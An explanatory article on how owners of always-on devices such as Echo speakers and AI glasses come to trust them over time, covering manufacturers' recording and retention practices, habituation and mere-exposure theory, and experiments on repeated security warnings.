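# Trust in always-on AI devices over time: familiarity, habituation and whether users stop noticing what is recorded

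## What always-on devices record, and five reasons a user may seem unconcerned

Always-on devices are household or wearable products whose microphones, cameras or other sensors stay ready to capture data without a new command each time. Smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo are the best known, but the category also includes security cameras, robots that drive around the house with a camera, and glasses with a built-in AI assistant. People live with these devices for years, and researchers study whether owners come to trust the device and its maker more over that time, whether they stop noticing that it records, and whether telling them where the recordings go makes any difference.

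Device owners can seem equally unconcerned whether they have good reason not to worry, have given up, or never understood the device. Suppose Maria bought an Echo speaker two years ago and put it on the kitchen counter. Her partner, Tom, uses it for music and timers, and his mother, Ruth, moved in last spring. One evening at dinner, the speaker's light comes on although nobody has spoken to it, and the conversation continues. To understand why, the reader first needs to know what the light means.

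### From the microphone to the company's servers

When Maria says, "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes," the speaker's microphone is already on. A program on the speaker has been comparing the sound in the room with the acoustic pattern of the wake word, the phrase a voice device listens for before it starts to record and send speech. Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) says this sound stays in a short buffer in temporary memory, where new audio continuously overwrites the old. The company's current account, *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, likewise says that by default the speaker doesn't store or send audio until it detects the wake word or somebody presses a button. "Always on" therefore refers to the microphone and doesn't mean that Amazon receives everything the household says.

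When the pattern matches, a ring on the speaker turns blue and the speaker starts sending audio to Amazon's servers, including a fraction of a second from before the wake word. The ring is a recording indicator, a light, sound, icon or movement that tells people a sensor is capturing data. Owners can add a short tone. The servers then run a second, more powerful check for the wake word, which Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* calls "cloud verification". If that check fails, Alexa stops processing the audio and ends the stream, but some of the conversation in the kitchen has already been sent. A false activation, meaning any recording that starts although nobody said the wake word or meant to start it, can end this way. The name "Alex" or a voice on television can be enough to cause one. The ring lights up for false activations too, and that is probably what happened at dinner.

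The wake word also limits recording less than it once did. Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, has Follow Up Mode on by default on compatible speakers, so Maria can add a second request without repeating "Alexa". Amazon concedes that the speaker may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a follow-up. Jackson (2025) reported in *Do You Hear What I Hear?* that from 28 March 2025 Amazon also withdrew a setting that had let Echo devices process commands without uploading the recording. A few requests, such as switching on a lamp, still work when the internet is down, but the speaker uploads the recording once the connection returns.

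Software on the servers transcribes the recording, works out what Maria wants and sends back a response. If the request involves a "skill", an add-on from another company, the skill's developer may receive the transcript but not her voice. The recording and transcript then go into a history in the Alexa app, where Maria can play back the audio, including audio from false activations, and delete it. Amazon and Google both kept such recordings permanently by default in early 2019, when Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues questioned owners of the two companies' speakers for *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019). Alexa owners can now have recordings deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save any, in which case Amazon keeps the transcripts for 30 days. Even after a deletion, Amazon may keep records of what Alexa did in response to a request, and it may go on using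 systems that it has already trained on the deleted data.

Amazon also uses customers' interactions with Alexa to train its machine-learning models and to target advertising. As part of the training, people review what the company calls "an extremely small sample" of these interactions, for instance to catch a question about the weather in Austin that Alexa heard as Boston. Users can restrict this use of their voice recordings in the app. Someone who asks Alexa for recipe ideas may later see advertisements for cooking utensils, unless they turn off interest-based advertising.

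Defaults differ by manufacturer. The table compares Alexa with Gemini for Home, the newer assistant on Google speakers, and includes the terms in Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* and Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025).

| Service | Audio | Transcripts | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa (Amazon) | In the account history; owner can choose deletion after 3 or 18 months, or no saving | As for audio; 30 days if the owner saves no audio | A very small sample of interactions |
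| Gemini for Home (Google) | Saved only if the owner opts in | 18 months by default; up to 24 hours with the history setting off | Some interactions; audio only with separate consent |
| Siri (Apple) | Not stored unless the owner opts in | Up to two years, under a random identifier | A subset of transcripts, which may stay longer than two years |
| Meta AI on glasses (Meta) | Stored by default for up to one year; detected false activations go within 90 days | Up to one year | Trained reviewers, who hear voices at an altered pitch |

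Google does not use conversations with Gemini for Home to show advertisements, but the text of requests to its older Assistant may influence which ones it shows. Someone with both assistants at home would have to remember both rules.

All of this relies on what the makers themselves say. Outsiders can measure when a speaker sends data and to which address, but they cannot track what happens to a recording on the company's servers.

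### Cameras that move and cameras that people wear

A household can learn which part of a room a fixed camera covers. A robot carries its camera from room to room and may need it just to find its way, so its movements are a poor guide to what it stores. Amazon's home robot, Astro, offers person detection and "visual ID", the company's name for recognising a registered face. Google's terms for its Nest cameras illustrate what may happen to home video afterwards. Google analyses picture and sound for activity while the camera is on, and if the owner turns on recording, it keeps the footage for a period set by the subscription plan, such as 5 or 60 days. The owner is responsible for telling visitors. Speakers are gaining cameras too. Slashdot's *Amazon Puts a Camera In Its Echo Studio So Alexa Can See* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Amazon began selling an Echo Studio speaker with a camera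 that lets the owner watch the room from elsewhere. A version without the camera is still on sale.

AI glasses often mainly record people other than the wearer. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) distinguishes photos and videos that the wearer saves for later from camera use by the AI in the moment, and the data are handled differently. A saved photo stays on the wearer's device unless the wearer shares it or turns on cloud storage, where it remains for 30 days. If the wearer asks Meta AI about something in view, the glasses take a picture that never appears in the wearer's gallery. Meta stores it, and contractors may look at it, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* (2026). Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* that Meta introduced an opt-out from training on this visual data in September 2026. The wearer makes that choice,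 and Fortune (2026) pointed out that people in the picture may not have agreed to anything. In answers written for shop staff, Meta makes the wearer responsible for asking them. A white light on the frame shows bystanders when the glasses are capturing.

### Trust, justified trust and familiarity

Trust here means a user's expectation that the device and the company behind it will work well and handle data in the user's interest. Researchers usually divide it into three parts. *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists these as competence (skill at the job), benevolence (a tendency to act in the customer's best interest) and integrity (dependability). In Maria's kitchen, competence is the timer going off when it should. Benevolence would be Amazon passing up a profitable use of the recordings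 because the household would object. Integrity would be Amazon deleting recordings after three months once Maria has chosen that limit. She can check the timer every day, but Amazon handles the recordings on servers she will never see, and two years of punctual timers are hardly any evidence of its benevolence or integrity.

Trust is justified when it rests on evidence of how the device actually handles data. This evidence varies in strength. Published terms show what a company has promised. The history in the Alexa app is better on one point, because Maria can check whether it includes anything from last night's dinner. A network monitor goes a little further. IoT Inspector, the open-source program that Khatun and colleagues used, lists the internet addresses that devices in a home contact, how often they contact them and which countries the data go to. None of this evidence shows what happens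 to data inside the company, so justification is a matter of degree. It also goes out of date. An owner who checked in 2024 that an Echo processed commands locally had good grounds for trust at the time, but needed new evidence after March 2025.

Familiarity is the ease and sense of normality that come from repeated contact with a device, whether or not the person has learned anything about how it handles data. Maria might well call this trust in a survey, but her reasons would show that it was familiarity. "We've had it for two years and nothing has happened" is weak evidence that the device is safe, because misuse of a recording would usually leave no sign that she could notice at home.

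### Five explanations for doing nothing

Privacy vigilance means noticing data capture and being ready to act on it. Protective behaviour is anything a person does to limit capture, such as muting, unplugging, deleting recordings or moving a conversation. There was no sign of either when the ring lit up at dinner, and there are five different possible explanations.

Ruth may never have known that the speaker records her. She did not set it up, she does not have the app, and she may think the blue ring means the speaker is plugged in. A user can also know that the device has a microphone without knowing that a person may review the recordings. Asking Ruth what she thinks happens to a recording, without suggesting an answer, would help show what she knows. Transparency means accurate and understandable information about what the device collects, where the company stores it and who receives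 it. If Ruth never knew, this information should surprise her, and she may start to act on it. A resigned user would already know it.

Tom may have known all along and got used to it. In the first weeks he broke off whenever the ring lit up, and now he talks through it. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated, harmless stimulus, when the cause is not tired senses or muscles. If Tom ignored the ring from the first day, he has not habituated to it, so somebody needs a record of how he behaved at the start. If he has habituated, a changed cue should bring the response back, which psychologists call dishabituation. Maria could test this by switching on the tone that accompanies each upload. If Tom goes back to breaking off, he had stopped noticing the ring but was still concerned about being recorded. A glance alone proves little, because anybody, including Ruth, looks up at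 a new noise.

Resigned users know that their data is being captured but believe they can do nothing about it. Such a user would hear the same tone, know what it meant and go on eating. Privacy fatigue is a related state in which people tire of the effort of protecting their data and stop trying. If Maria has privacy fatigue, she will probably accept a protection that requires no effort from her, for example if Tom finds the three-month deletion setting and only asks her to agree. If she is resigned, she will tell him that it makes no difference, and he would have to show her that it does.

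A user who is resigned to having little control over her recordings might be right. Wearers of Meta's glasses in the United States can delete their stored voice recordings but can no longer opt out of the storage, Engadget reported, and EFF, an American digital-rights group, considers it very hard for a wearer to know where footage goes. A researcher therefore has to check the user's belief against the actual settings before calling it a mistake.

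A user may also seem unconcerned because the household acted long ago. Suppose that Maria and Tom agreed in the first month to talk about money upstairs. Dinner conversation is now about school and football, so they have nothing to protect when the speaker's ring lights up. Khatun and colleagues distinguish such non-technical measures from technical ones, such as blocking some of a device's traffic or giving it a separate Wi-Fi network. A visitor in the second year could inspect technical measures but would not notice the avoided conversations, and would see three people behaving naturally around a speaker. Removing the speaker for a few weeks would test this explanation. If the family starts talking about money in the kitchen again, the speaker was the reason they had stopped. Under the other four explanations, removing it should change very little about what people say.

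Lastly, Maria may have looked into what the device records and found it acceptable. She has listened to what false activations caught, set a limit on storage and decided that she can accept the rest. She can then give accurate reasons for her trust, based on how her data is handled. Her trust should also change when the facts do. If she learned that Amazon had changed its terms, she would look again, while someone relying on familiarity would probably ignore the change. A resigned user may know the facts equally well, so the researcher also has to ask whether Maria expects the company to act in her interest.

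These explanations can overlap. If Tom has habituated to the ring and is also resigned about Amazon, the new tone will get his attention again but won't lead him to act. Three people at one table can have three different reasons, and a survey of the account holder would pick up only one of them. Asking about recording also affects the result, because the question is a new stimulus, and Tom will probably notice the ring on the evening after an interview. Malkin and colleagues avoided any direct mention of privacy until the end of their questionnaire, but they still had to open by asking owners whether they knew that the assistant stored their requests. A study of whether Tom has stopped noticing therefore has to observe him before it includes any questions.

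## Theories of why repeated use could raise trust and lower attention

Using an Amazon Echo for two years could change how much people notice its blue light ring, how much they like the device, or what they believe about Amazon. These changes can happen separately, and different theories explain them. Most of the theories are older than smart speakers, and some rest on experiments with rats or nonsense words, so their predictions about home use are extrapolations.

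### Habituation to a light or a sound

Psychologists still use a 1966 list of the features of habituation. After a meeting of researchers who study habituation in many species, Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2009) updated the list in *Habituation revisited* and added a tenth feature about long-term effects. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) quote the full list in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*. The table applies most of the list to Tom.

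| Feature of habituation | Prediction for Tom and the blue ring |
|---|---|
| The response falls with repetition until it levels off | He looks up less each week, then hardly at all |
| It recovers at least partly when the stimulus stops for a while | He notices the ring again after a holiday |
| It falls faster after repeated recoveries | After the second holiday he stops noticing sooner |
| It falls faster when the stimulus is weak or frequent | A small light that comes on ten times an evening loses his attention sooner than a weekly siren |
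| Repetition still has effects after the response has levelled off | Two years of the ring delay his recovery more than two months would |
| The loss spreads partly to similar stimuli (generalization) | He half ignores a similar light on a new camera |
| A different stimulus can restore the response (dishabituation) | After hearing a new tone, he notices the ring again |
| Dishabituation weakens with repetition | After some weeks the tone no longer has this effect |

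Tom shows dishabituation only if he responds more to the ring after hearing the tone. Responding to the tone alone is not enough. The longest-lasting effects on the list persist for weeks, so the list does not cover a period as long as two years in a kitchen.

Frequent signals lose their effect quickly, but they may also regain it quickly. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) discusses an experiment by Davis, who exposed rats to a startling stimulus at different rates and then gave them all the same test. The rats exposed to it less often responded less in the test. If this holds at home, a user would soon stop noticing a speaker that signals often, but might notice it again after a weekend away. The user would take longer to stop noticing a camera light that comes on twice a day, and longer to start noticing it again.

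Habituation can also depend on the setting. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) opens with a sleeper who no longer hears the bedside clock but lies awake listening to it after taking it to the sofa for a night. According to Allan Wagner's model, the familiar bedroom activates the memory of the ticking, and people respond less to a stimulus that is already active in memory. In an experiment the paper reviews, people learned to ignore a distracting shape that kept appearing over a picture of the countryside. The next day, the shape distracted them again if the background had changed to an industrial landscape, but not if it was the same. However, two studies that measured skin conductance found no effect of a changed setting. If habituation to a device does depend on the setting, moving Maria's speaker to the living room might bring back Tom's attention,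 and a robot that carries its light from room to room might stay noticeable for longer than a speaker that never moves.

Every prediction in the table needs a stimulus, and most recording provides none. The microphone makes no sound while it listens for the wake word, and nothing in the kitchen changes when a reviewer at Amazon plays a clip. Strictly speaking, users like Tom habituate to the ring, the tone or the sight of the speaker on the counter, not to data capture itself. If Amazon kept recordings for longer, the ring would look the same and Tom would have no new reason to look up. After seeing the ring with a thousand timers, he also ignores it when it signals an unwanted recording.

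Tom may not know that this has happened. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, describe habituation as involuntary and unconscious, and infer from brain scans that people may not notice that a warning is new. They therefore consider self-reports a poor way to measure habituation. They also distinguish it from habit, which is an act people have learned to perform automatically in response to a cue. If Tom says "Alexa, stop" without thinking whenever the ring comes on, he has a habit, and he still registers the ring at some level.

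### Liking what is familiar

Repetition can also make people like a thing more. Zajonc (1968) proposed in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* that repeated exposure is enough for this, even if nothing pleasant accompanies it. "Mere exposure" means only that the person can perceive the thing. The paper opens with a news story about a student who attended a class at Oregon State University inside a big black bag. Over two months, the other students went from hostility to curiosity and finally to friendship.

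To test the idea, Zajonc had 72 people read out invented words, some once and others up to 25 times. He then told them the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each meaning was. All twelve words got better ratings from the people who had seen them more often. Different people saw different words often, so the result could not be due to some words sounding more pleasant than others. To check whether the words had just become easier to pronounce, Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at, for about two seconds at a time. The effect appeared for all but one of the characters.

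The ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling added about the same amount. If Maria sees the speaker 20 times a day, she has seen it 600 times after a month and 14,600 times after two years. The count grows 30-fold between the end of the first day and the end of the first month, and about 24-fold over the next 23 months. On a logarithmic curve, her liking would therefore rise slightly more in that first month than in the following 23. A researcher who first measured her liking in the second year would miss most of the change.

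Liking may eventually fall with further repetition. Pooled results from 81 articles show liking rising and then falling in an inverted U for visual stimuli, though not for sounds. Advertising researchers expect a similar pattern, in which familiarity first makes an advertisement more effective and later less so. Attention to security warnings, however, drops from the start, as *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports. Maria could thus grow fonder of the speaker during the same weeks in which she stops noticing its light. She would not need to notice the speaker consciously to grow fonder of it, if Zajonc (2001) was right that recognition memory cannot explain the effect of repetition on liking.

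Zajonc also collected findings closer to household life. In an experiment by Becknell, Wilson and Baird, women tended to choose the box of stockings with the brand name they had seen more often on slides. Moore and Gilliland played records to students once a week for 25 weeks, and the students came to like the classical music more but not the jazz. A study described in *The Psychologist* also didn't find the mere-exposure effect with faces. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016) uses mere exposure to explain why users' opinions of a robot eventually improved.

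Zajonc also recognized that liking could cause exposure, since people may grow many roses because they like roses. Similarly, owners who dislike their smart speakers put them away, so people who still use one after two years may have liked it from the start. Even where exposure does raise liking, it may not raise trust. Zajonc's participants rated words and characters, and their ratings are weak evidence of whether they would trust a company with recordings. Someone can be fond of a speaker and still think that Amazon will use the recordings for whatever makes money.

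### Familiarity without a decision

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the sociologist Luhmann (2000) warned against confusing familiarity with trust. Familiarity is unavoidable, because people can only act from within a world they already know. Trust is a way of dealing with risk. A parent who hires a babysitter shows trust, because they could avoid the risk by staying at home but choose to go out, and will regret the choice if it turns out badly. Luhmann calls it confidence when people don't consider an alternative at all, as when most people leave the house every morning without wondering whether to carry a weapon. If something goes wrong, a confident person blames the outside world, while a trusting person also has to question their own decision.

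Maria trusted Amazon in this sense on the day she bought the speaker, because she could have chosen not to buy it. By the second year she no longer asks herself whether to keep it plugged in, and her trust has turned into confidence. Ruth never made a decision, because the speaker was already on the counter when she moved in. Trust in the broad sense of an expectation covers both attitudes, so a survey could give Maria and Ruth the same score. On Luhmann's account, repeated use removes the occasions on which they would ask whether to trust Amazon, but it needn't make either of them any surer about the company.

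Luhmann observed that confidence becomes trust again once people see that they could avoid the relationship, so a notice asking Maria to accept new terms might make her reconsider whether to trust her device. Confidence and trust can also collapse suddenly after a symbolic event. Luhmann's example is the discovery that scientists have falsified data. A single report about misused recordings could have the same effect on a household that had used its speaker contentedly for years.

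Luhmann also described people who lack confidence in a system they cannot leave: "One can only feel unhappy and complain about it." This is close to resignation. A speaker is easier to avoid than money or the law, but perhaps not for Ruth, who would have to ask her son to unplug the one in his kitchen.

In *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, Frederiksen tested Luhmann's ideas in interviews about trust between people and disagreed with part of them. The interviews suggested that trust and risk are different ways of perceiving others and managing uncertainty, and that people do not combine them in a single decision. If the same is true of products, Maria may never have weighed any risk in the shop. She may have bought the speaker because she had ordered from Amazon for years and it felt familiar, in which case she made no deliberate decision to trust that familiarity could later replace.

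### Confirmed expectations

People also learn through use whether a product meets their expectations. According to expectation-confirmation theory, which Khatun and colleagues apply to smart homes, users are satisfied when a technology meets the expectations they had before adopting it, and satisfaction strengthens their intention to keep using it. Both decline if the experience falls short. Maria expected her speaker to set timers and play music, and it does, so the theory predicts that she will keep using it.

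A user can go through this whole chain without learning anything about her data. Khatun and colleagues therefore study a narrower expectation, that the devices and the companies behind them handle personal data in the user's interest. In everyday use, people mostly leave this expectation unexamined until someone shows them where their data goes, as Khatun and colleagues did when they tested the theory.

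Users can underestimate or overestimate how much data a device collects and keeps. Khatun and colleagues cite a lab study by Al-Ameen and colleagues in which about 30% of users wrongly believed that their smart-home devices did not collect personal information such as their name. In the same study, 58% thought that a device stored their data forever, when it discarded the data after a time. According to the theory, accurate information about these practices should lower satisfaction among people who expected no collection and raise it among people who expected permanent storage, even if they own the same device.

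The original theory also includes only one response to disappointment, using the product less. Khatun and colleagues add another, blocking some of the device's communications while continuing to use it. Continued use therefore doesn't necessarily show trust. Maria might keep the speaker for the timers while expecting the worst about the recordings, and her two years of use would look the same as that of a neighbour who trusts Amazon completely.

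### Learning from quiet months

A short calculation shows how much evidence two years without visible harm provide. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real device.

Let *p* be the probability, before the first month, that the device is safe, meaning that nobody will misuse its recordings. If it is not safe, let *h* be the chance of misuse in any given month, and let *d* be the chance that Maria would notice the misuse. An unsafe device then produces a visible misuse with probability *hd* each month and a quiet month with probability 1 − *hd*. A safe device produces only quiet months. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the device is safe after *n* quiet months is:

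P(safe) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − hd)ⁿ)

Suppose Maria starts undecided (*p* = 0.5) and an unsafe device has a 10% chance of misuse each month (*h* = 0.1). The table shows the probability that the device is safe, depending on how readily she would notice misuse.

| Chance of noticing misuse (*d*) | After 6 quiet months | After 24 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.93 | over 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
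| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Years without noticed misuse justify trust in a device only if the user would have noticed misuse. If Maria would notice every misuse, two such years raise the probability that her device is trustworthy from 50% to 93%. If she would notice only one misuse in fifty, two years raise it to just 51%, and reaching 93% would take about 105 years.

Maria would notice some kinds of misuse. If a stranger used the speaker to order goods, she would see the charge, and if someone spoke to her through a hacked camera, she would hear it. For these, *d* is close to 1, and two years without any sign of them are good evidence that they haven't happened. But if an employee listened to clips out of curiosity, she would almost certainly never find out. She could easily make the mistake of treating both kinds alike. She would then be 93% sure that nobody misuses the recordings in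 any way, when her experience supports barely more than even odds that there is no hidden misuse.

The result also depends on where she started. With *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.02, she is still at about 90% after two years. She could truthfully report high trust and long experience in an interview, although the experience added almost nothing to her trust. A study that measures trust only once cannot separate trust built by experience from trust that was there at the start.

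Maria can raise *d* by checking the history in the Alexa app every month. Journalists and regulators also raise it if they would uncover a misuse and she would hear about it. Habituation lowers *d* because once Tom has stopped noticing the ring, he is less likely to catch an unwanted recording. A quiet month in the second year is therefore weaker evidence that there were no unwanted recordings than a quiet month in the first, even though the two feel the same to him.

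The formula assumes that *h* stays constant and that each month is independent of the others. But a company can change its terms or its owner, and it can store a recording now and misuse it years later, so recordings made during a quiet month could still be misused. A long quiet period is therefore weaker evidence about the future than the table makes it appear.

### When tuning out is reasonable

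There is a good case for Tom's inattention, because attention is limited and most repeated signals are harmless. Gershman's example is the plant *Mimosa*, which folds its leaflets when touched. Folded leaflets interfere with photosynthesis, so a plant that stayed closed throughout a rainstorm would lose photosynthesis to a defence it didn't need. After repeated touches, *Mimosa* opens again. Temple University reported a similar view from the neuroscientist Brock Kirwan, who studies security warnings. He said that habituation is not necessarily bad, because brains have no reason to devote maximum resources to everything.

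Gershman turned this into a mathematical model in which habituation is the best response to uncertain signals. The organism keeps an estimate x̂ of how strong the source of a signal is, with an uncertainty σ, and compares it with a threshold ψ above which the source counts as a threat. It responds with this probability:

y = Φ((x̂ − ψ) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the distance from the threshold into a probability. If the estimate stays one unit below the threshold and the uncertainty is 2, the probability of a response is about 31%. After many repetitions the uncertainty might fall to 0.5, which lowers the probability to about 2% because the organism has become surer that the signal is harmless. If the signal is strong enough to exceed the threshold, repetition increases the response instead.

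Tom's attention to the ring fits this well. If it lights up 20 times a day and he pauses for three seconds each time, the pauses add up to about 12 hours over two years, nearly all of it for timers and songs.

The argument fails when a rare signal matters but looks like all the others. In Gershman's model, the strength of the signal indicates danger. The blue ring is as bright for a timer as for a false activation while Ruth is talking about a medical diagnosis. The harm from being recorded depends on the conversation, and the light doesn't indicate what is being said. Vance and colleagues point out that filtering saves energy for stimuli that predict something good or bad, but Tom's filtering can't separate those stimuli from the rest.

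Whether Tom should keep looking up depends on how often the ring signals a recording he would want to keep private, and on how sensitive that recording is. If one lighting in a thousand catches something private, he would spend 50 minutes pausing for each such recording. That is too long to protect a conversation about football, but it might be worth it for a bank password. A habit such as muting the speaker before he opens the bank's letters could give him the same protection with less effort, because he wouldn't have to notice the ring. Amazon could also help by playing a distinct sound when the cloud check finds that an activation was false, so that Tom would know there was a recording to delete.

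## Experiments on repeated warnings and recording lights

Hardly anyone has a record of how they first responded to the light on their speaker. Researchers have built such records for security warnings, the boxes that appear on a screen when a website or app may be dangerous, by measuring attention from the first exposure onwards. Much of this work comes from Anthony Vance, Bonnie Brinton Anderson, Brock Kirwan, Jeffrey Jenkins and their colleagues, who began it at Brigham Young University. Recording lights are closer to the situation in Maria's kitchen than security warnings are, but the main experiment on them tested whether people notice a light at all, not whether they stop noticing it over time.

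### The second exposure

The Utah group looked for habituation in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that indicate how active each part of the brain is. When a person sees the same picture again, the areas that process it usually respond less, an effect called repetition suppression. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that the response in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply at the second exposure to a warning and fell further with each later exposure.

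Tiredness from a long session in a scanner could produce a similar decline, so Kirwan and colleagues mixed new pictures in with the repeated ones. They showed 22 people, most of them men in their twenties, 20 security warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary programs such as Word. Each picture appeared six times, in random order, for three seconds each time. Another 20 screenshots appeared once each. Habituation would lower the response only to the repeated pictures, whereas tiredness would also lower the response to the new ones.

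Repetition changed the activity of 15 brain regions. In 13 of them, activity declined over the six viewings. The effect was large, with repetition explaining 35% to 56% of the variance left after accounting for the other factors in the analysis, depending on the region. Activity rose in the other two regions, which belong to a network that is more active when the mind wanders.

The warnings got a stronger response than the ordinary screenshots in some brain regions, including the anterior insula, which is active when people anticipate something unpleasant. But in those regions the response to warnings declined about as fast as the response to screenshots of Word, so recognising a picture as a sign of danger did not prevent habituation. Similarly, if Tom learned that the blue ring means Amazon is receiving the conversation, he might respond to it more strongly at first but still lose interest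 at the usual rate.

*Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes an experiment in which people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first and about 2 seconds after three exposures. Part of that drop is probably because they had already read the message, so it doesn't necessarily mean they became less careful. Brain scans that show a weaker response to repeated warnings leave the same doubt, because they don't show whether people go on to behave less safely.

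### Five days in the scanner

A single session also can't show what happens overnight. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days. During the scans, a camera tracked their eyes and counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. People make fewer fixations on a picture they remember. Vance and colleagues published a fuller analysis in 2018, together with a field experiment.

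Each person saw 20 warnings four times a day, always with the same appearance. Another 20, which the researchers call polymorphic warnings, each appeared once a day with an added symbol, once on a red background, once jiggling and once growing larger. A new appearance should keep the warning from matching the viewer's memory of it, and so hold attention for longer.

People made an average of 9.1 fixations per viewing on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a session, fixations fell by about 0.25 with each further viewing of a warning, or roughly 0.76 between the first viewing of the day and the fourth. By the next day people had regained 0.37, about half of that loss. If the ring works the same way, Tom will notice it a little more at breakfast than he did the night before, but a little less from one day to the next. In the brain scans, the overnight recovery was also weaker by the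 end of the week and no longer statistically significant on the fifth day.

People kept paying more attention to warnings that changed their appearance. Within a session, fixations fell by about 0.20 per viewing for changing warnings, compared with 0.31 for fixed ones. The difference was smaller over the whole week, with a drop of about 2.2 fixations over 20 viewings for a fixed warning and about 1.7 for a changing one. By then people had seen each version of a changing warning only five times, so part of the advantage may come from less repetition of each picture. To maintain the advantage for years, a designer might have to keep producing new versions.

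The participants were all between 19 and 29, came from one university and looked at 260 pictures a day, far more than anyone sees in ordinary life. The 2017 paper concluded that single-session experiments can validly stand in for longer ones, because the pattern of decline held all week. This makes the older experiments more credible, but a week is only about one per cent of the time Maria has owned her speaker.

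### Three weeks of app permissions

The field experiment tested whether people also act less safely as their attention fades. Vance and colleagues set up an app store and told students it was unconnected to the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to download three of ten apps to their own Android phones and rank them. Before each download, a box listed the permissions the app requested.

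The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions: charging their credit card, deleting their photos, selling their browsing data or recording microphone audio at any time. The students had to pass a quiz on this list before they started. At least one of the first three apps a student picked each day asked for a forbidden permission, so to follow the instructions, the student had to cancel the download and choose another app. The analysis covers 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 permission boxes a day. The box always had the same design for 55 of them, while the other 47 saw 16 designs in rotation, half of them animated.

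Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, the students with the fixed design rejected 55% and those with the changing design 76%. For the fixed design, the researchers' statistical model comes down to this formula if the recovery after breaks is left out:

log(P / (1 − P)) = 2.08 − 0.027n

P is the probability of rejecting a risky app, and *n* is the number of boxes the student has already seen. The formula gives 89% at the start and 54% after 15 weekdays, when a student seeing 4.7 boxes a day has seen about 71. The 54% is close to the actual result. With the changing design, each box lowered the left-hand side by 0.012 instead of 0.027. A break of a day or more multiplied the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.2.

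The formula doesn't work for predictions over years. If Tom sees the ring 20 times a day, he passes 71 exposures on the fourth day, and after two years his predicted chance of responding would be practically zero. Real habituation levels off and partly recovers during breaks. Three weeks is too short to show where it levels off, and for a device that stays in the kitchen for years, that level matters more than the speed of the initial decline.

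The students still seemed to care. In a questionnaire at the end, they rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at 6.0 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 2.0 for harmless ones such as changing the wallpaper. They may partly have been repeating what the researchers had told them. Even so, over the previous three weeks many of them had let through more and more apps that requested the forbidden permissions, as one would expect if they were paying less attention but were still concerned.

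The decline could also have causes other than reduced attention. None of the risky apps did any harm, so the students may have decided that the warnings were false alarms. They may also have grown tired of looking for replacement apps, a form of privacy fatigue. But the apps were equally harmless for both groups, and replacements were equally tedious to find. These explanations could therefore account for the 11-point fall among students who saw the changing design and a similar part of the 32-point fall among the others, but they do not easily explain the remaining 21 points. Both groups started at 87%, so the changing design was not simply more alarming. The 21-point gap is therefore the best evidence in this experiment that habituation to the look of a warning changes what people do.

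People could in principle stop paying attention to a warning and still act safely. In *When Tuning Out Helps*, Guo, Mudgal and Sikolia (2025) suggest that people who repeatedly see misinformation labels on short videos may "tune out the label but not the risk", because repetition also trains a quick, automatic caution. So far their evidence is pilot data. In a kitchen, Tom might lower his voice whenever the ring lights up without being aware of seeing it. Students using the app store had plenty of practice at rejecting risky apps, but if they developed such a reflex, it wasn't strong enough to keep their rejection rate from falling.

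### Ignoring a warning on its first appearance

If habituation spreads to similar signals, people could ignore an important warning the first time they see it. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this online with 600 people. Participants decided whether pictures of Batman were photographs or drawings. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". A security message replaced this box after the first picture for half the participants, and after the fifteenth for the other half, who had by then clicked through 14 score boxes.

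The message most similar to the score box was a request for the user's location. About 25% of people who saw this request straight away allowed it, compared with about 46% of those who had first clicked through 14 score boxes. For a similar-looking request to install a browser extension, the share rose from about 25% to 39%. For two messages with a different design, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet that contained macros (small programs), the share of people who clicked through didn't change significantly.

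The researchers used a picture of a yellow duck to check for fatigue. If people had sped up because they were tired or wanted to finish, they would also have dismissed the duck faster after 14 score boxes than at the start. They responded faster to the location and extension requests, but not to the duck. Participants rated the security messages as similarly worrying whether they had seen them early or late. As in the app store, people's stated concern did not reflect the change in their behaviour.

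The evidence is less clear than the click rates suggest. After 14 score boxes, people also responded somewhat faster to the message about saving a program, although the researchers treated this as no change. The effect on the extension request only just reached significance, in a test that checked only for an increase. The researchers also acknowledge that participants might have learned where to click. That would be a learned movement rather than a loss of attention, and it would carry over most easily to boxes with a similar layout.

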